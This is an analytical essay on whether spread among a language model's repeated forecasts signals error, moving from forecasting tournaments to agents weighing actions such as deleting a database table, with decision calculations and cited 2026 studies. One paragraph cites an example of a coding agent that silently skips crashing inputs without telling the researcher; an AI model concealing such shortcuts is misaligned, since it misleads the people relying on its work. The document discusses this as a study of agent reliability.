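Suppose that for a group of questions the market forecast is 40%, the model's is 60%, and 45% of the events happen. The market is closer, so replacing it with the model would be a mistake. But moving a quarter of the way from the market to the model gives 45% and improves the average Brier score by 0.0025. If 35% of the events happened instead, the best λ would be negative, so the combined forecast should move away from the model. The gap between model and market is the same in both cases, so its size alone isn't enough to tell whether the model helps.

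Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 resolved questions that had forecasts from markets, human crowds or statistical models. Four open language models answered each question without search. The best model scored 0.0946, much worse than the recalibrated external forecasts at 0.0757. Combining model and external forecasts, with weights learned from earlier questions separately for each source, scored 0.0732, a 3.35% improvement over the external forecasts alone (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). The gain was similar on 1,173 later questions, but its interval included zero.

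The language models received less weight on market and crowd questions with more participants. Their combined weight averaged 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the lowest participation and 0.03 in the quarter with the highest. The models could add only about half as much to the external forecast when they were shown it before answering.

Tiwari and colleagues tested whether model disagreement and other signals could predict when a single model would beat the external forecast. They measured each signal by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen win above a randomly chosen loss, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Disagreement scored 0.589, or 0.608 after they fitted it to past results. The models' stated confidence scored between 0.463 and 0.501 before fitting, and an estimate based on past performance against the external source scored 0.681.

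So disagreement was a weak but real improvement on stated confidence. However, the paper doesn't precisely define disagreement for this test, and elsewhere uses the word for the gap between a model and the external forecast. It can't mean the spread of repeated samples, because each model gave one forecast per question at a temperature of zero. Tiwari and colleagues did use the standard deviation across the four models as an input to several more flexible methods of combining the forecasts. The best of these scored 0.0730, not significantly better than the simpler combination's 0.0732. These methods also used many other inputs, so the result doesn't isolate the standard deviation's contribution.

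## Forecasting the consequences of actions in open-ended settings

Tournament questions come with written criteria for settling the answer, and the forecaster's behaviour doesn't affect that answer. A software agent, in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, has neither advantage when it forecasts the effects of its next step. Suppose an agent tidying a company's database finds a table that seems unused. Before deleting it, the agent asks its model five times, "If I delete this table, will any of the company's programs fail within 30 days?" The answers are 5%, 7%, 8%, 9% and 11%, with a mean of 8% and a spread of 2 points. This small spread is a weaker guide to the forecast's error than it would be on a tournament question.

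### Someone has to name the harm

The five forecasts estimate only the chance that a program will fail. Suppose the deleted table held the only copy of records that the company must keep by law, and no program read it. The question then resolves "no" and the forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.0064, although the deletion did serious damage. The agreement between the runs is not evidence about the lost records, because the question didn't cover them.

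The agent could first ask its model for a list of possible harms. Reber and colleagues found that models were poor at predicting which facts their own forecasts would disagree about, which suggests that such lists may have gaps. They give the example of a coding agent that writes a program for a researcher and skips every input that crashes it, without saying so. The researcher's decision to accept the code depends on whether the skipped inputs matter, but the researcher doesn't know to ask. Reber and colleagues leave open how to find such points in plans and code changes, where the runs produce no single number to compare.

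The order of the steps may also matter. In *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026), the model states what an action should achieve, lists concrete ways it could fail, and only then checks them. If the model raises and checks concerns in one loop, it tends to raise only those that seem easy to resolve.

Several runs can produce a longer list than one. If each run names a particular harm with probability q, the chance that K independent runs all miss it is

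(1 − q)^K

If a harm has a one in ten chance of being named in each run, the chance that every run misses it is 35% with ten independent runs and about 0.5% with fifty. Lists of harms that differ a lot between runs therefore suggest that more runs would find more harms. But if the model has no chance of naming a harm, more runs won't find it, and the lists may agree perfectly while all omitting it.

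### The forecast depends on the action

Programs sometimes fail for other reasons, so the agent needs to estimate how much the deletion changes the risk. Suppose three runs forecast a 10%, 20% and 30% chance of a failure if the agent deletes the table, and 8%, 18% and 28% if it doesn't. Each set of forecasts has a spread of about 8 points, but the deletion adds 2 points in every run. The agent should get both forecasts from each run and measure the spread of the differences.

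The effect of an action also depends on what other people do. For example, another team may be about to launch a program that reads the table. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, measured how much this matters in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and the orders take effect together. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on records of human games. Given every player's orders, it predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time. Given only one player's orders, as an agent would have in practice, it was correct 20.8% of the time. Larger models and longer game histories helped little.

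Ni and colleagues then changed the agent's orders and used the game's rules to calculate the true effect. When the change made no difference to the board, their trained models still predicted a difference 52% to 60% of the time. This fell to between 29% and 33% when the models were given the other players' orders. One likely reason is that a model assumes different opponent moves for each of the two actions, so the difference it predicts comes from those assumptions rather than from the action. This is another reason to have one run forecast both options from the same assumptions.

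An agent that picks the option with the best forecast will tend to pick one whose forecast is too optimistic. Ni and colleagues had an agent choose the best of up to ten candidate actions according to a model's predictions. When the model wasn't given the other players' orders, the predicted gain grew with the number of candidates but the actual gain did not. If ten options each have an 8% chance of harm and the forecasts vary around it with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest forecast will average about 3.4%. Forecasting the chosen option again with fresh runs would remove the optimism that comes from random variation, but not an error that recurs across runs.

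If the agent acts only when it forecasts little harm, its record will contain no outcomes for actions it forecast to be more harmful. Its developer therefore can't check whether the spread of those forecasts predicted their error.

### Harms that nobody notices

Even when the agent acts, the result may not be visible. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change a system without producing informative output. If people record "no harm" whenever they see none, the record will understate the risk and may hide a real relationship between spread and error.

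Suppose deletions cause harm 8% of the time when the runs agree and 16% when they don't. If the company notices every harm in the first group but only half of those in the second, it will record 8% for both and wrongly conclude that spread doesn't predict harm. If staff instead investigate more thoroughly after the runs disagree, they will find a larger share of the harms in those cases, and spread will look more informative than it is.

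### Rare, severe harms hardly affect the average score

Suppose 1% of some kind of action causes harm. A forecaster who always answers 0% has an average Brier score only 0.0001 worse than one who always answers 1%, a difference that few tests could detect. But if a harmless action gains 1 and a harmful one loses 999, an agent should act only when the chance of harm is below 0.1%. If it trusts the 0% forecast, it will act every time and lose an average of about 9 per action.

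Simulating the future many times doesn't fully solve this. Even many samples may miss an unlikely outcome, according to *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026). In its example, a driver imagines changing lanes, and every imagined future may be safe because none includes a car in the blind spot. For an outcome with a 1% chance, about 300 independent simulations are needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A model that states probabilities can give the 1% figure in a single run, but only if it has identified the outcome as possible.

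Testing whether spread identifies the dangerous actions also takes a lot of data. If harm followed 0.1% of the actions with a narrow spread and 1% of those with a wide one, testing a thousand of each would produce about one harm in the narrow group and ten in the wide group. A developer who can't accept that many severe harms will need to run the test in a simulated environment.

### Disagreement in learned simulators

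Learned simulators, not language models, provide the most direct evidence on whether disagreement among predictions of an action's effects tracks the error in those predictions. A learned simulator, or world model, is a neural network trained to predict what happens after a given action. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, studied several world models on Cheetah, a simulated running figure.

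In one test, Vakalis measured how much five separately trained versions of a simulator called PreJEPA disagreed, and compared this with their error in predicting the figure's camera image. When the actions came from a controller that performs the running task, the behaviour most familiar to the simulators, disagreement ranked the errors fairly well (ρ = 0.678, 95% interval 0.635 to 0.719). When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.027 (−0.029 to 0.080). Vakalis calls the second result inconclusive, though the interval is consistent with at most a very weak relationship. In a follow-up, the relationship weakened as either the starting situation or the actions became less familiar.

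This is discouraging for agents in open-ended settings, because they most need a warning when they are about to do something unfamiliar. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) also notes that uncertainty estimates based on a simulator's predictions can stay too low for unfamiliar combinations of situation and action. Berger and colleagues (2026), whom Vakalis cites, report that disagreement can fall during a long imagined sequence while the physical error grows.

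The failure may not be universal. In two other families of simulators, disagreement ranked errors with correlations of 0.776 and 0.417 across situations and actions of varying familiarity. Part of these correlations could arise because unfamiliar cases raise both disagreement and error, much as difficult questions do for forecasters. When Vakalis added a measure of distance from the training data to the disagreement, the ranking improved slightly for PreJEPA and worsened slightly for the other two families, so there is no ready-made correction for unfamiliarity.

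These results may overstate how well disagreement among sampled forecasts predicts their error, because the five PreJEPA versions were trained separately and so probably share fewer errors than repeated runs of one language model do. Vakalis also stresses that ranking errors differs from calibrating uncertainty. Disagreement can show which of two predictions is more doubtful without showing how likely either is to be wrong.

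Vakalis also found that three versions of a simulator called LeWorldModel represented the figure's current speed well enough for a simple readout to recover it, but their predictions of how an action would change that speed were worse than assuming no effect. Likewise, an agent that describes a database accurately may be wrong about what deleting a table will do.

### The nearest tests with language models

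No published study seems to have compared the spread of a language model's sampled forecasts with their error when the model predicts the consequences of its own actions. The closest study, *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026), trained a small language model on about 500,000 logged runs of machine-learning programs to predict what a new program will print, including any crash and the final score, without running the program. On 1,700 new programs, its prediction matched the real output 77.9% of the time.

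Ko and colleagues measure confidence by the probability the model gives to its first prediction, which is whether the program will crash and with what type of error. More confident predictions were more often right. Their agent therefore relies on confident predictions and usually runs the program when confidence is low. The agent spent 30% to 40% less time running programs while broadly maintaining the quality of its solutions.

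The result shows that a language model's uncertainty can help an agent decide when to check a predicted consequence. But this measure comes from a single run, not from disagreement between runs, and the test programs belonged to 17 tasks that the model had seen in training. The only drawback of running a program is the time it takes, so Ko and colleagues' agent can check a prediction by carrying out the action, whereas the database agent can't safely test a deletion by deleting the table.

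In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) had four models each answer 200 factual questions ten times by searching a fixed set of documents. A model was right 82% to 87% of the time on questions where its runs took at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% of the time where they took four or more. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, this relationship weakened for most of the models and vanished for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Runs were consistent but wrong on 5.5% to 10% of the questions, and such cases made up 61% of Claude's errors. The questions had known answers, so the study is evidence about agents' reliability but not about their forecasts of consequences.

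Researchers could run the missing test in an environment they can restore to an earlier state. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) return an agent to the same point in a task and carry out each option from there. Sampling several forecasts for each option beforehand would also let researchers compare spread with error for actions the agent would not have chosen.

Such a test should record decisions as well as forecasts, because an agent may not act on its forecasts. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), fabricated evidence about unpredictable events moved agents' stated probabilities by 3 points and their decisions by 48. A developer who monitored only the forecasts, or only their spread, would have missed most of the change.

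### When a check is worth making

Whether the agent should act on an uncertain forecast depends on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose a harmless deletion gains 1 and a harmful one loses 9. If the chance of harm is p, the expected gain is

(1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p

The agent should therefore delete the table only if the chance of harm is below 10%. At the mean forecast of 8%, the expected gain is 0.2. The spread doesn't affect this calculation, so an agent that must decide immediately and trusts the mean should delete the table whether the runs all returned 8% or varied widely around it.

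The spread can matter if the agent has time to check something first. Suppose half the runs give a 1% risk, on the assumption that no program uses the table, and half give 15%, on the assumption that a monthly report does. Suppose also that the two assumptions are equally likely to be true and that each risk is correct if its assumption holds. The agent can search the company's code for the table's name. If it finds nothing, it deletes the table, for an expected gain of 0.9, and if it finds the report, it leaves the table alone and gains nothing. Before subtracting the time and effort of checking, the expected gain is 0.45, which is 0.25 more than from deleting the table without checking. The agent should therefore be willing to check if the time and effort reduce the gain by no more than 0.25.

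If the scatter is only noise, the chance of harm is 8% whichever run the agent looks at. A check then can't distinguish a low-risk case from a high-risk one, and the expected gain remains 0.2. The forecasts could be the same 1% and 15% whether the scatter is noise or the runs disagree about a fact the agent can look up, so the agent has to read their reasoning to tell which it is.

Even when two possibilities really differ, checking which one is true is worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision. The table shows this for several pairs of values for the chance of harm, where both values in a pair are equally likely.

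| Chances of harm | Mean | Spread | Expected gain without a check | Expected gain with a free check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or 15% | 8% | 7 points | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 5% or 11% | 8% | 3 points | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 7% or 9% | 8% | 1 point | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1% or 25% | 13% | 12 points | 0 | 0.45 |
| 12% or 40% | 26% | 14 points | 0 | 0 |

The last row has the widest spread, and finding out which chance is right would improve the Brier score most there. But the check is worth nothing in that row, because the agent shouldn't delete the table in either case. The check is worth most in the row with 1% or 25%, because it can justify an action that the agent would otherwise have to give up.

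Zhang and colleagues found a similar problem with warnings based on the risk of failure. The risk alone didn't show whether help would make a difference. When the estimated risk was above 0.7, handing the task to an expert was the best choice in 46% of situations and giving up was best in 48%.

Real checks are also imperfect. If the code search identifies the right possibility only 80% of the time, a reassuring result lowers the chance of harm from 8% to 3.8%, and a worrying one raises it to 12.2%. The agent acts only after a reassuring result, which it gets half the time, so its expected gain is 0.31. The check is still worth 0.11, less than half the value of a perfect one.

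A check can be useful even when the sampled forecasts agree. Every run might put the chance that a report uses the table at 50%, average the forecasts of 1% and 15% for the two cases, and return 8%. The spread would be zero, but searching the code would still raise the expected gain from 0.2 to 0.45. The agent would learn this by asking what could change the forecast rather than by measuring the spread.

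### Agreement before an irreversible step

Now suppose all five runs return 2%. Taken at face value, deleting the table has an expected gain of 0.8. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the runs share a mistake, such as relying on an outdated list of the company's programs, and that the chance of harm is then 90%. The overall chance of harm is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 90% = 10.8%

The expected gain is now −0.08, so the agent shouldn't delete the table. The spread is zero in either case.

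This possibility matters much less if the agent takes a reversible step. It could rename the table instead of deleting it. Any program that needs the table would then fail at once, and the agent could change the name back. Suppose renaming gains 0.9 if it is harmless and loses only 1 if it isn't. At a 10.8% chance of harm, its expected gain is still about 0.69. Deleting the table is better only if the chance of harm is below about 1.2%.

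The company would need about 240 comparable deletions without harm to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the risk is that low. Five runs that agree on 1% can't replace that record, since they may all depend on the same outdated list. The agent has a good reason to search the code if the runs disagree about whether a report uses the table, but even if they agree, it needs evidence from outside the runs before it takes a step it can't undo.
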